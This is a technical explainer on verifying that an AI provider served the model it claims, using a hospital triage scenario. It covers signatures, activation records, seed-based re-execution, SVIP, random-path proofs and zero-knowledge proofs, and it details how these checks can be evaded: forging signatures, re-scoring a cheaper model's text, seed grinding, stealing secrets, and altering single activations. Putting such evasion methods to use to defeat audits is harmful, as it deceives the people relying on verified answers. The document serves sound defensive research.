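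Tests that compare only text have the same limitation. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* reports that its test, applied to more than 600 models, found 80–90% of the derived models (recall), and that 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived (precision). This is useful to a developer who suspects that someone has copied a model, but a hospital would want to know whether the model had changed, and the test is designed to ignore many such changes.

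### Signatures from the output layer

A language model's output layer also imposes geometric constraints on every set of scores the model produces. The layer turns the final activation, a list of *d* numbers (typically a few thousand), into one score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) use a further constraint in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Just before the output layer, nearly all current models rescale the activation to a fixed length, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The output layer then stretches and rotates that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse that is unique to the model.

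A tiny invented model shows how the check works. Its final activation is a pair (*a*, *b*) with *a*² + *b*² = 1, and its three tokens get the scores

*z*₁ = 2*a*, *z*₂ = *b*, *z*₃ = *a* + *b*.

Every output therefore satisfies *z*₃ = *z*₁/2 + *z*₂, which is the linear constraint, and (*z*₁/2)² + *z*₂² = 1, which is the ellipse. The scores (1.2, 0.8, 1.4) pass both. The scores (1.2, 0.9, 1.5) pass the first but give 1.17 in the second, so this model did not produce them. (Log-probabilities differ from scores by a constant that is the same for every token, and a real check removes it.)

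Finlayson and colleagues tested this method on outputs from four open models, after adjusting each model's outputs to satisfy the others' linear constraints. The model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it. The checker needs only the outputs from one generation step and the output layer's parameters, not the prompt or the rest of the weights.

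The checker needs the probability of every token at that step, or at least of *d* tokens. A service that returns only the top 20 provides far too few, now that several providers have restricted the workaround for recovering the rest.

How hard a signature is to forge depends on who is forging it. An outsider can work out the linear constraints from an ordinary interface and then produce numbers that satisfy them. Forging the ellipse signature is much harder, because the number of queries grows slightly faster than *d*³ and the time to fit the ellipse grows as *d*⁶. Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipse for a model with *d* = 64. At *d* = 4,096, the fitting would take about 69 billion times as long. They call the signature only "forgery-resistant" because they can't rule out a shortcut that avoids the fitting. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proves that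 forging a related signature, based on how a model ranks its tokens, is hard in a formal sense, but the proof concerns recovering parameters that reproduce the signature. Whether someone could fake individual outputs is still an open question for both signatures.

The triage provider has version 4.1's output layer, so it could move a cheaper model's scores onto version 4.1's ellipse and return the result. The ellipse can therefore expose a reseller that lacks a closed model's weights, but it offers little protection against the developer. It also depends only on the final layer, so fine-tuning that leaves that layer unchanged doesn't alter the signature.

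### Choosing the challenges

In a challenge-response test, the auditor sends unpredictable inputs to the endpoint and compares its responses with those of a trusted reference model that the auditor holds. *Trust from afar*, a study of GPT-2, a small, older language model, measured how many queries such a test needs to detect fine-tuned, compressed, backdoored and adaptive variants.

Detection depended more on the kind of challenge than on the kind of modification. One responder switched between models in a way that defeated challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge was enough to detect it. A backdoored variant passed every ordinary set of challenges but failed the first query that took the trigger into account.

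A challenge can't distinguish two models that answer it identically, however often the auditor sends it. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if one specific three-token sequence triggers a backdoor, a random challenge has roughly a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of containing that sequence at any given position. An auditor could send millions of random challenges without telling the models apart, but would need only one query if they knew the trigger.

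The result suggests that the hospital should prioritize a variety of challenges over a large number of them. It should mix faint collapsed lungs, poor exposures and unusual notes with routine images. *Trust from afar* says that no statistical test alone can rule out a provider switching models during an audit, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof to each response (see "Zero-knowledge proofs of inference").

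### A secret test for image generators

The gap between identification and verification also appears outside language. Yao and Juarez, in *SPRINT*, consider a provider that gets one checkpoint of an image generator certified and later serves a cheaper one that is nearly the same. (A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.)

Their verifier collects images from the certified checkpoint, uses a secret key to select pixel positions, and trains a small model to predict the pixels there. Because that model has learned the regularities of one generator, its predictions are worse on images from another. To identify a source, the verifier trains one such model per candidate and picks the candidate with the lowest error. To verify a claim, it trains only on the certified checkpoint's images and rejects any image whose error exceeds a threshold set using only genuine images.

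On generated faces, identification was 99.17% accurate among 12 varied generators and 98.83% accurate among six close checkpoints. Verification reached an average AUROC of 0.993 against neighbouring checkpoints that the verifier had never trained on. These results are stronger than most of the language results, and they come from images the generator produces anyway. One reason may be that an image contains thousands of values in which a generator can leave traces. An urgent or non-urgent label has only two possible values, so the method would not transfer to the triage model's scores.

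The secret key is meant to stop a provider from editing images until they pass. In the identification experiments, attempts to disguise or fake a source succeeded about 1% of the time or less. But Yao and Juarez assume that attackers never see the detector's verdicts or obtain the key, and they did not test attacks on verification. A secret key also doesn't help if the generators' images are too similar. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) shows that if small edits can bring one generator's images close enough to another's, even the best possible verifier will fail when it has only the image.

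### What text alone can establish

The best-known theoretical limit for text comes from *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, which reports that outputs alone cannot in general identify their source model. The result depends heavily on assumptions from E. M. Gold's 1967 work on language learning. In this setting, an observer sees an endless sequence of a model's outputs, in which every string the model can produce eventually appears. How often a string appears carries no information. After each string the observer guesses a model, and succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on the right one.

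With infinitely many candidates, the observer can fail to identify the model. For example, one model might be able to write the letter x any number of times in a row, while for every number *k* another model stops at *k*. No finite sample can distinguish the unlimited model from one with a sufficiently high limit. If the list of candidates is finite and each is treated simply as a set of possible strings, the observer eventually settles on the right one, but there is no bound on how long this takes, and the observer may never know that the guess has settled.

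The observer also can't distinguish two models that can produce exactly the same strings and differ only in how probable those strings are, even if they are the only two candidates. This result is the most relevant to real models because it applies to practically all language models. The temperature formula gives every token some probability, so two models with the same vocabulary can both produce any text unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens.

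But a real auditor can count. Once frequencies carry information, two fixed and different distributions *P* and *Q* can always be told apart with enough samples. If *P* is the true source, each token adds on average

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σᵢ *P*(*i*) ln[*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)]

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of *P*. Take the two-token vocabulary from the first section, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 under *P* and 0.5 each under *Q*. *D* is then about 0.11, and it takes about 63 tokens on average to move from even odds to 1,000 to 1.

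This calculation is possible because the auditor has a fixed list of candidates and can score the same text under each one. If every rival were as distinct as *Q*, doubling the list would require only about six more tokens for the same confidence. The theoretical paper estimates that the number of possible source models doubles about every six months, but this growth mainly raises computing costs. Attribution is statistically difficult because so many of the new models are fine-tuned copies of old ones, which makes *D* small. If versions 4.0 and 4.1 differed by only 0.01 per token, a 60-token explanation of the patient's score would typically shift the odds by a factor of 1.8. Reaching 1,000 to 1 would take about 690 tokens.

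When the evidence is this thin, a method can return several names instead of one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) does this for model ancestry, narrowing a list of candidates to a set that contains every true ancestor with a probability of at least 1 − α. The guarantee covers only models on the original list. Investigators could ask the triage provider which models it was running that night, but a provider that had concealed a substitution would have a strong incentive to omit the substitute.

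## Records of internal computation and re-execution

A provider could leave a substitute off its list of running models, but investigators who hold version 4.1's weights can run that version on the patient's request and compare the result with what the hospital received. The urgency scores are simple to compare, since they should differ only by rounding if version 4.1 answered. The written explanation is harder to compare, because a rerun will probably word it differently even if the provider was honest.

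To get around this, the provider can keep a record of the original computation, such as some of the activations, a commitment to all of them, or the random seed. A verifier later repeats part or all of the computation with the claimed weights and compares the results.

This check takes less work than generating the answer. The model generated its tokens one at a time, but a verifier already has the whole text and can process every position in a single pass, which uses a chip much more efficiently. According to *DiFR*, a chip often processes three to five times as many tokens per second this way. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, reports that its own audits were up to 100 times faster than generation.

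### TOPLOC: keeping the largest activations

An obvious record would be all the activations in the model's final layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,096 numbers per token, or 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. Hashing them would save space, but a hash changes completely if one number rounds differently, so honest providers would fail. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, keep only the largest activations, which rounding disturbs least. The method has four steps:

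1. Every 32 tokens, the provider picks the 128 final-layer activations with the largest magnitude and notes their positions among the 4,096.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, with position as the input and activation as the output. The record consists of the polynomial's coefficients and one further number needed to decode them, and takes up 258 bytes.
3. The verifier runs the claimed model over the prompt and the returned text in one pass, and finds its own 128 largest activations at the same tokens.
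4. It evaluates the polynomial at its own positions and compares the results with its own activations.

An example with two activations shows why the polynomial works. Suppose the largest activations are 5 at position 2 and 3 at position 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The polynomial 8 + 4*x* gives 16 at position 2, which leaves 5, and 36 at position 7, which leaves 3. The provider stores only the coefficients 8 and 4. A verifier with the same model evaluates the polynomial at positions 2 and 7 and gets 5 and 3, matching the activations. If a different model's largest activation is at position 4, the polynomial gives 2 there, which is unrelated to that model's activation.

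The comparison has to tolerate rounding. Computers store an activation as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For 16-bit models, the verifier rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It compares mantissas only where the exponents match, and also rejects the record if their mean difference is above 10 units or their median difference is above 8.

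In tests with different chips and different software for the attention layers, at most 28 of the 128 exponents in an honest record were mismatched. When another model had produced the record, at least 125 were mismatched. The hidden system prompt that was hardest to detect, a short instruction to praise tacos in every response, still caused at least 67 mismatches. The method also detected every case in which the provider claimed 32-bit precision but ran the model at 16 bits.

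Ong and colleagues report no errors of either kind, but they chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same test results. The hardware tests also covered only 1,200 answers per pair of setups (400 prompts on each of three models). Even if the thresholds had been fixed in advance, finding no false alarms in 1,200 independent answers would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.25%, or 91 false alarms a year at the hospital.

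Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models, and think that telling them apart reliably may require the verifier to use the same hardware and attention software as the provider. They also expect light fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be hard to detect. *DiFR* describes TOPLOC's single threshold as unsuccessful at detecting quantization. A customer could also abuse the method by searching for prompts that cause rounding errors large enough to make an honest provider fail.

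The records take little time to make and check, and little space to store. For a model with 13 billion weights, making the record added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking took 81 milliseconds. A 60-token explanation would need less than a kilobyte of records, so the hospital could keep a year's worth in under 30 megabytes.

### Text that the claimed model did not write

TOPLOC has a more serious weakness, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A provider can generate text with a cheaper model, then run the claimed model over the finished text to produce activations that match the verifier's. That single pass costs much less than generating the text with the claimed model. Reported log-probabilities have the same weakness.

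A valid TOPLOC record therefore shows that someone ran the claimed model, or something very close to it, on this prompt and text, but not that the model generated the text. *DiFR* describes such a record as proof that the text can be reconstructed, not proof of how it was generated. In the hospital's case, a smaller model could have written "no acute findings" and version 4.1 could have only processed the finished text. This substitution wouldn't affect the urgency score if the verifier recomputes it directly, since a score involves no choice of wording.

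### Fixing the seed

The missing evidence is about how the software picked each token. Computers make random draws with a generator whose output depends entirely on a starting number, called the seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can repeat the draws.

*DiFR* presents a check of this kind, Token-DiFR, for a sampling method that many serving programs use. The software adds random noise *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to each token's raw score *z*ᵢ and picks the token with the highest total. With noise of the right shape (a Gumbel distribution), this gives every token the same probability as the temperature formula in the first section. The verifier computes the scores with the claimed weights, adds the same noise and finds its own winner, *v*. If the provider returned token *c*, the gap is

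δ = (*z*ᵥ + *T*·*g*ᵥ) − (*z*_c + *T*·*g*_c).

The gap is zero if the tokens agree. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 and 1.4. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the provider should return the second token. If it returned the first, the gap is 0.3, too large for ordinary rounding to explain. If the second noise value had been 1.1005, the totals would be 2.1 and 2.1005, and rounding could easily lead an honest provider to return either token.

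A single near-tie between candidate tokens can make two honest runs diverge. *LLM-42* reports that runs mostly agree on the next token when the preceding text is the same, and that texts diverge mainly after the first mismatch. The verifier avoids this problem by judging each token given the provider's own preceding text. In *DiFR*'s tests, more than 98% of tokens then matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold calibrated on legitimate configurations.

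This check distinguished 4-bit copies from the originals with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, it detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of the promised 1.0 within a few thousand tokens. The same change was harder to detect in Qwen3-30B-A3B when two types of chip counted as legitimate, because normal differences between the chips widened the range the verifier had to accept.

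A single 60-token explanation is well short of 300 tokens, so a lightly compressed version 4.1 might pass. A second method in *DiFR* needs far fewer tokens to check the weights. It compresses activations with a random projection, and two output tokens were enough to recognise a 4-bit copy. Used alone, this method has the same weakness as TOPLOC, but an auditor could use the seed to check which model generated the text and the activations to check the precision.

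A provider that knows about the seed check still has little room to cheat. It could draft an answer with a cheap model and run version 4.1 over the draft. But to pass the check, it would have to replace every token that version 4.1 would not have picked with that seed, which would make the finished text version 4.1's own answer.

The provider must not be able to choose the seed after the answer is given. If the whole answer is the word "routine", and version 4.1 gives that word 10% of the time, about one seed in ten produces it, so the provider could try seeds until one fits. With a 60-token explanation and an average probability of one half per token, only about one seed in 10¹⁸ would fit. The hospital can prevent such a search even for short answers by sending the seed with its request. At temperature zero there is no noise and no seed is needed, so auditors can already check open models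 by re-execution without the provider's help.

Averaging can hide a small but important edit. Inserting "no" before "collapsed lung" may produce only one very large gap among 60 tokens. The standard score also caps extreme gaps so that outliers don't dominate. When a single answer is disputed, investigators should look at the largest gap as well as the average.

### SVIP: a check without the weights

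The checks so far require the verifier to have the claimed model's weights and a chip big enough to run them. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) is designed to let ordinary users check providers themselves. It assumes a marketplace where a platform connects users with small companies that rent out computing power. The platform has the weights and trains the check in advance, so the user needs only two small networks, which take up about 1.4 gigabytes of memory.

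The check is a task that only the claimed model's activations are supposed to make easy. For a prompt *x*, the provider takes the final-layer activations *h*(*x*), adds a code *t*(*s*) that the platform derived from a secret *s*, and passes both through a small network *g*. It returns the resulting 1,024 numbers, *z*, along with its answer. The user knows *s* and computes a target *y*(*x*, *s*) from the prompt and the secret. A second small network, *f*, tries to predict that target from *z*, and the user accepts if

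‖*f*(*z*) − *y*(*x*, *s*)‖ < η.

The platform trains the networks so that the prediction is close to the target when *h*(*x*) comes from the claimed model, and sets η so that about 95% of responses from that model pass.

The system needs the secret because otherwise a provider could compute the target and search for numbers that *f* maps onto it, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against a version of the system with no secret.

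Sun and colleagues tested five claimed models with 13 to 70 billion weights against six substitutes with at most 7 billion. The check wrongly flagged the honest provider on 3.0–4.4% of prompts and missed a substitute on at most 2.4%. For Llama-2-13B, the check took the provider 1.7 milliseconds and the user 5.6 milliseconds. Because the substitutes were much smaller than the claimed models, the results don't show how the check would handle version 4.0 or an 8-bit copy. At the average false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the hospital would get about 1,270 false alarms a year from an honest provider. Pooling 30 prompts makes errors about the provider as a whole extremely rare if it either always or never substitutes, but doesn't help verify which model answered for the one patient who was harmed.

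After a few hundred prompts with the same secret, a provider that knows the system can also train an adapter that makes a cheap model's activations look like the claimed model's. Sun and colleagues therefore change the secret every 400 to 600 prompts, which for the hospital means every four to six days. A provider could also pose as many customers and collect pairs of secrets and codes. With 200,000 pairs, an attacker could recover up to 40% of new secrets for one of the models, and with a million pairs, between 60% and 92%. The platform would have to retrain the networks before an attacker could collect that many pairs. Retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one chip.

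In SVIP, *z* depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so even if the secrets stay safe, a provider can run version 4.1 on the request, compute a valid *z* and return another model's response. A pass is therefore evidence only that the claimed model processed the patient's request. TOPLOC at least ties its record to the returned text.

### Checking a random path through the computation

The provider can also commit to the weights and reveal only a few, so that the verifier doesn't need to hold them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) does this with Merkle trees. A Merkle tree hashes values in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. The root is a commitment to all the values. To reveal one of eight values, the provider sends that value and three hashes, from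 which anyone can recompute the root.

Someone trustworthy must first publish a root for the claimed model's weights. When the provider answers a request, it sends a second root for the trace, meaning all the activations from that computation. Only then does the verifier choose a random path. It starts at one output value, moves to one of the activations that fed into it, and continues back through the layers to the input. At each activation *a*ⱼ on the path, the provider reveals the activations and weights that feed into it, and the verifier checks that

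*a*ⱼ = φ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ),

where φ is the layer's fixed non-linear function.

Suppose an activation has inputs of 0.5 and 2.0, the committed weights are 0.4 and 0.3, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The result should be 0.8. If the provider runs a substitute model whose first weight is 0.1, the trace contains 0.65 and the check fails.

Checking scattered activations would be less effective than checking a path, because related models often compute nearly the same values in their early layers. A path always includes late layers, where differences tend to be larger, and it ends at the input, which the verifier knows.

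Anchuri and colleagues compared this with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system (see "Zero-knowledge proofs of inference"), using Llama-2-7B and one consumer graphics chip. They took zkLLM's proof size from its original paper and measured the times themselves.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time to commit or prove | 5.8 ms to commit | 388.3 s to prove |
| Proof size | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
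| Verification time | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |

The provider's work is about 67,000 times faster than with zkLLM, although the 5.8 milliseconds cover only the commitment, and each later opening takes another 0.007 milliseconds. But the random path checks only a tiny part of the computation, whereas zkLLM's proof covers all of it.

### When the path misses the difference

The path test assumes what Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation, which means that if two models give sufficiently different outputs, their activations also differ in enough places to detect a difference along a random path. They tested this on two image classifiers with the same architecture, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 dog pictures that both classified correctly, they tried 50 paths per picture, and the average difference along a path was never below 0.070. For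 the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, the average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

These results support the assumption for the models tested, but the Llama experiment used only 25 pieces of text. Any real system would also need some tolerance for rounding. Anchuri and colleagues warn that cheating might be mistaken for rounding error when the model is quantized, and leave that case to future work.

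The formal argument by Anchuri and colleagues covers a provider that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's trace. A provider that knows the test might instead forge a trace to fit the committed weights. The researchers tried this for Llama by adjusting activations step by step, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. They also tried swapping the scores of the most and least likely tokens and searching for activations to match. This came closer, with a smallest difference of 0.031, but still left visible discrepancies.

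These attacks were designed to make the whole trace plausible, but a cheater may not need to do that. If the cheater alters one activation in a layer of *N* and computes everything afterwards correctly, a random path has only a 1/*N* chance of detecting the change. In a layer of 4,096, the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of detecting it. At 3.4 megabytes per path, those paths would total roughly 40 gigabytes.

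Anchuri and colleagues seem too optimistic in arguing that models with a binary output are safe from arbitrary cheating because a cheater can only flip the label. A triage provider could change one activation just before the output by enough to turn "urgent" into "routine", then calculate the label correctly from the altered value. The checked path would probably not include the altered activation. So a pass is decent evidence against lazy substitution of a noticeably different model, but weak evidence against tampering by a provider trying to cover up an injury.

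The verifier doesn't need the full weights, but each proof reveals some of them, along with some activations. A 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so revealing all the weights would take thousands of proofs. A provider that treats its weights as a trade secret might still object.

Storage could be a problem for investigations months later. The hospital can keep the trace's tiny root, but the provider can answer a later challenge only if it has kept the trace or can recreate it exactly. The trace in the Llama test covered 192 arrays of 64 by 4,096 values, about 100 megabytes at 16 bits. At 100 answers a day, traces of that size would take up 3.7 terabytes a year for one hospital. Recreating the trace would avoid the storage but requires deterministic serving.

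### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A single altered activation is easy to find if a second party has also done the whole computation. In refereed re-execution, two parties claim different outputs for the same request, and a referee determines which claim is right by recomputing one step. Such a dispute could arise if the investigators' expert reran the patient's request with version 4.1's weights and got a different score from the provider's.

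Both parties list their activations in the same order and commit to the list. Each entry also contains a hash of all the earlier activations, so if the parties agree on one entry, they agree on everything before it. The referee then uses binary search to find the first entry on which they disagree. In a computation with eight steps, it might find that the parties agree at step 4, disagree at step 6 and agree at step 5, so the first disagreement is at step 6 and both accept the inputs to that step. The parties reveal those inputs and the committed weights, the referee recomputes the step, and the party with the wrong result loses.

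Each round halves the remaining steps, so a trace of 50 million activations needs about 26 rounds. How long the search takes depends mostly on the rules for replying. It takes under half a minute if each round lasts a second, but could take just over a day if the parties have an hour to reply each time. Both parties also have to run the model first and keep or recreate their traces.

If at least one of the two parties, the provider or the expert, is honest, the method identifies the correct output, however many activations were altered. The result is meaningless if both are wrong. A provider gains nothing from knowing how the check works. But both parties need the full weights, and the referee needs a trustworthy commitment to them.

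The parties also need identical arithmetic. If two honest parties use different chips, the search will stop at their first rounding difference, and the referee may reject one of them for it.

### EigenAI: rerunning the whole answer

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial design that makes the arithmetic identical and skips the search. The provider signs a record containing hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes encrypted copies of both. The request specifies the software image, chip type, driver version, decoding settings and seed. Anyone can dispute the answer during a set period. If someone does, a committee reruns the request inside protected hardware and compares the new answer with the original byte for byte.

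Alves and colleagues, who work for the vendor, ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips. All 10,000 runs matched exactly, including the token scores. No runs matched between an H100 and an older A100, so every checker must use the same type of chip as the provider. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the team turned on error correction. The deterministic matrix operations ran at 95–98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. This is a much smaller slowdown than those described earlier for deterministic serving, but the test covered individual operations, not a busy service that batches many customers' requests.

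A match shows that the declared model gives exactly this answer under the declared settings. A provider can still get the answer from a cheaper model, but the substitution will go undetected only if that model's answer is identical to the declared model's.

One honest checker is enough to notice a false answer, but not to settle the dispute. The design assumes that at least two-thirds of the checkers, weighted by the money they have put at risk, are honest. The provider loses its own deposit if fewer than two-thirds of the committee confirm its answer, so a dishonest group of just over a third could punish an honest provider. (Whether such penalties deter cheating is a question for "Whether partial guarantees are enough".)

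The system aims to keep the evidence available throughout the dispute period, whose length Alves and colleagues leave adjustable. In medicine, a missed tumour could come to light long after that period has ended.

Every member of the committee must also be able to run the model, which is not a problem if the model is open. But a triage company that refuses to give version 4.1 to one auditor would have to let a whole committee run it. The company would probably agree only if it trusted the hardware to keep the weights hidden (see "Signed receipts and attested hardware").

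## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A triage company that refuses to show version 4.1 to a committee of checkers could use a zero-knowledge proof instead. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. The company first publishes a commitment *c* to its weights. With each answer, it then sends a proof of this statement:

The prover knows weights *W* such that Commit(*W*) = *c* and *f*(*x*, *W*) = *y*.

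Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, and *f* is the model's architecture, the fixed series of operations that combine an input with the weights. The hospital can check the proof on an ordinary processor, and it learns nothing about *W* beyond what the answer reveals. As with EigenAI's reruns, a cheaper model's answer passes only if it is identical to version 4.1's.

### Turning a model into equations

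Proof systems mostly work with integers modulo a large prime, because arithmetic on them involves no rounding. The prover therefore scales the model's fractions up to integers, for example storing 0.37 as 37. It then writes the model as an arithmetic circuit, a long series of additions and multiplications whose results feed later steps. The values inside the circuit, including every activation, make up the witness. The prover commits to the weights once. For each answer, it also commits to the parts of the witness that the proof will refer back to, so that it can't change them after seeing the verifier's questions.

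Models also apply non-linear functions, such as exponentials, which take many additions and multiplications to express. The two parties instead agree on a table of valid input–output pairs for these functions, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 pairs. Replacing the exact functions with these tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001 across six combinations of model and text collection.

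### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum by evaluating one expression at one random point.

Suppose the prover claims that the values of *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 2*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + 3 over the four possible 0/1 inputs add up to 17, with all arithmetic modulo 97. The values are 3, 3, 5 and 6, so the claim is true. The check goes as follows:

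1. The prover replaces *x*₁ with a variable *z*, adds up the cases *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, and sends the result, 5*z* + 6. The verifier computes its values at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, 10. At *z* = 10 the polynomial gives 56, so the prover must now show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 56.
3. The prover sends *g*(10, *z*), which is 10*z* + 23. Its values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 33, which add up to 56.
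4. The verifier picks another challenge, 5, where this polynomial gives 73. It computes *g*(10, 5) = 20 + 50 + 3 = 73 and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 20. The values of the correct line, 5*z* + 6, at 0 and 1 add up to 17, so the prover instead sends 8*z* + 6, whose values are 6 and 14. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these meet at *z* = 0. At the challenge 10, the false line gives 86 instead of 56. The prover now needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 86, so it sends 40*z* + 23, whose values are 23 and 63. At the challenge 5, this line gives 223, or 29 modulo 97. But *g*(10, 5) is 73, so the verifier rejects the claim.

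These false messages would have worked only if one of the challenges had been 0, which has a probability of about 2%. Real systems use much larger primes. With 30 rounds, quadratic polynomials and a 254-bit prime, a false sum passes with a probability below 10⁻⁷⁴.

To check a matrix product at once, the parties treat each matrix as a polynomial whose values at 0/1 inputs are the matrix's entries. If any entry of the claimed product is wrong, its polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so checking one random point is enough. In a layer 4,096 units wide, the value at that point is a sum of 4,096 terms, which takes 12 rounds to check.

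The last step requires the values of two polynomials, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs. The weights are secret, so the verifier can't compute the first value. The prover opens the commitment *c*, which means supplying that value with a short proof that it agrees with *c*. The layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the prover supports the second value with another sumcheck on that layer. Sanjaya and colleagues describe how these checks continue layer by layer from the answer back to the request, which the verifier knows.

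In this exchange, the prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next challenge. If the hospital picks the challenges, the record may not convince a court, since the hospital and the provider could have agreed on them in advance. Many systems instead compute each challenge as a hash of all the earlier messages, so anyone can recompute it later. A cheating prover can then retry privately until it gets a challenge that lets a false proof pass, so the soundness bound has to allow for a huge number of attempts.

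Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates shared parameters from a secret and must then destroy the secret, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of the DeepSeek language model that needs no such setup. It seems sensible for investigators to prefer such a system, since they would otherwise need evidence that the secret was destroyed.

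### Why proving is slow

Proving usually takes far longer than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey that includes original measurements, gives four reasons.

Chips for machine learning are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers quickly. Many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide, and multiplying two of them takes several narrower multiplications. Newer systems use numbers 31 to 64 bits wide.

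The witness can also be much larger than the model. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model. A fine-tuning step involves more intermediate values than inference does. The system allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, some 200 times the size of the weights at 16 bits. It fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because it handles one layer at a time.

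Committing to so much data is itself slow. One hash-based method took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to a polynomial with 268 million coefficients and prove one of its values.

Memory limits which models and requests a prover can handle. Sanjaya and colleagues found that the peak memory of zkGPT, a system for proving GPT-2's answers, rose from 240.5 gigabytes for 64 tokens to 532.4 gigabytes for 256. Xia and colleagues found that another system, DeepProve, needed 260 gigabytes of main memory for 1,024 tokens on a model with only 0.27 billion weights. They could not get DeepProve to run a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration.

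Chips that speed up one cryptographic operation will help less than one would expect from their makers' figures, because the slowest step changes with the number of tokens. In zkLLM, opening commitments took the most time for 1,024 tokens (35.9% of the total), while computing the witness took the most for 2,048 tokens (44%).

zkComposer, the system Sanjaya and colleagues built, splits the model into parts and proves them at the same time. Neighbouring parts share one commitment to the activations that pass between them, so a prover can't end one part with certain values and start the next with others. If the prover handles the parts one after another instead, peak memory falls by up to 8.1 times.

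### Reported costs

*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, introduced the system that zkComposer builds on. Xia and colleagues list its original time as 21.8 seconds per inference, apparently for 32 tokens, which would be 0.68 seconds per token. Sanjaya and colleagues measured it again in 2026 and got 2.3 seconds per token on a machine with 192 processor cores. On that machine, zkGPT took about 1,560 times as long to prove the computation as the model took to run. The two per-token times come from different machines and input lengths, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on a system's original figures alone.

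Fewer absolute figures are available for image classifiers. The figure below comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 analysis of published costs, which took it from a preprint that doesn't describe its experimental setup.

| System | Model and input | Hardware | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | One A100 graphics chip | 803 s per pass | 2024, in Xia and colleagues (2026) |
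| zkGPT, remeasured | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 processor cores | 147.7 s, against 94.55 ms to run the model | Sanjaya and colleagues (2026) |
| zkComposer | GPT-2 | Same resources as zkGPT | Up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT | Sanjaya and colleagues (2026) |
| DeepProve | GPT-2; Gemma 3 with 0.27 billion weights | Server processors | Up to 174 and 86 tokens per minute | Xia and colleagues (2026) |
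| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | Server processor | 0.30 s per generated token | Xia and colleagues (2026) |
| NanoZK | One transformer block of width 128 | One server processor | 94.2 s per block | Wang (2026) |
| Unnamed classifier prover | VGG-16, one CIFAR-10 image | One processor core | 2.2 s per image | 2025 preprint, in noze (2026) |
| zkComposer | Three image classifiers | Same resources as zkCNN, an earlier prover | Up to 3.25 times faster than zkCNN | Sanjaya and colleagues (2026) |

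These rows are not directly comparable. zkLLM's proving time works out to 0.39 seconds per token, close to zkAgent's 0.30, but zkLLM runs on a GPU and proves one pass over a fixed text for a model about 100 times larger. zkAgent's figure is for generated tokens. The systems also differ in security level and in how they convert the model to integers. NanoZK's figure covers only one small block. Wang projects about 14 minutes for all 12 blocks of GPT-2, based on assumptions about how much faster a GPU would be.

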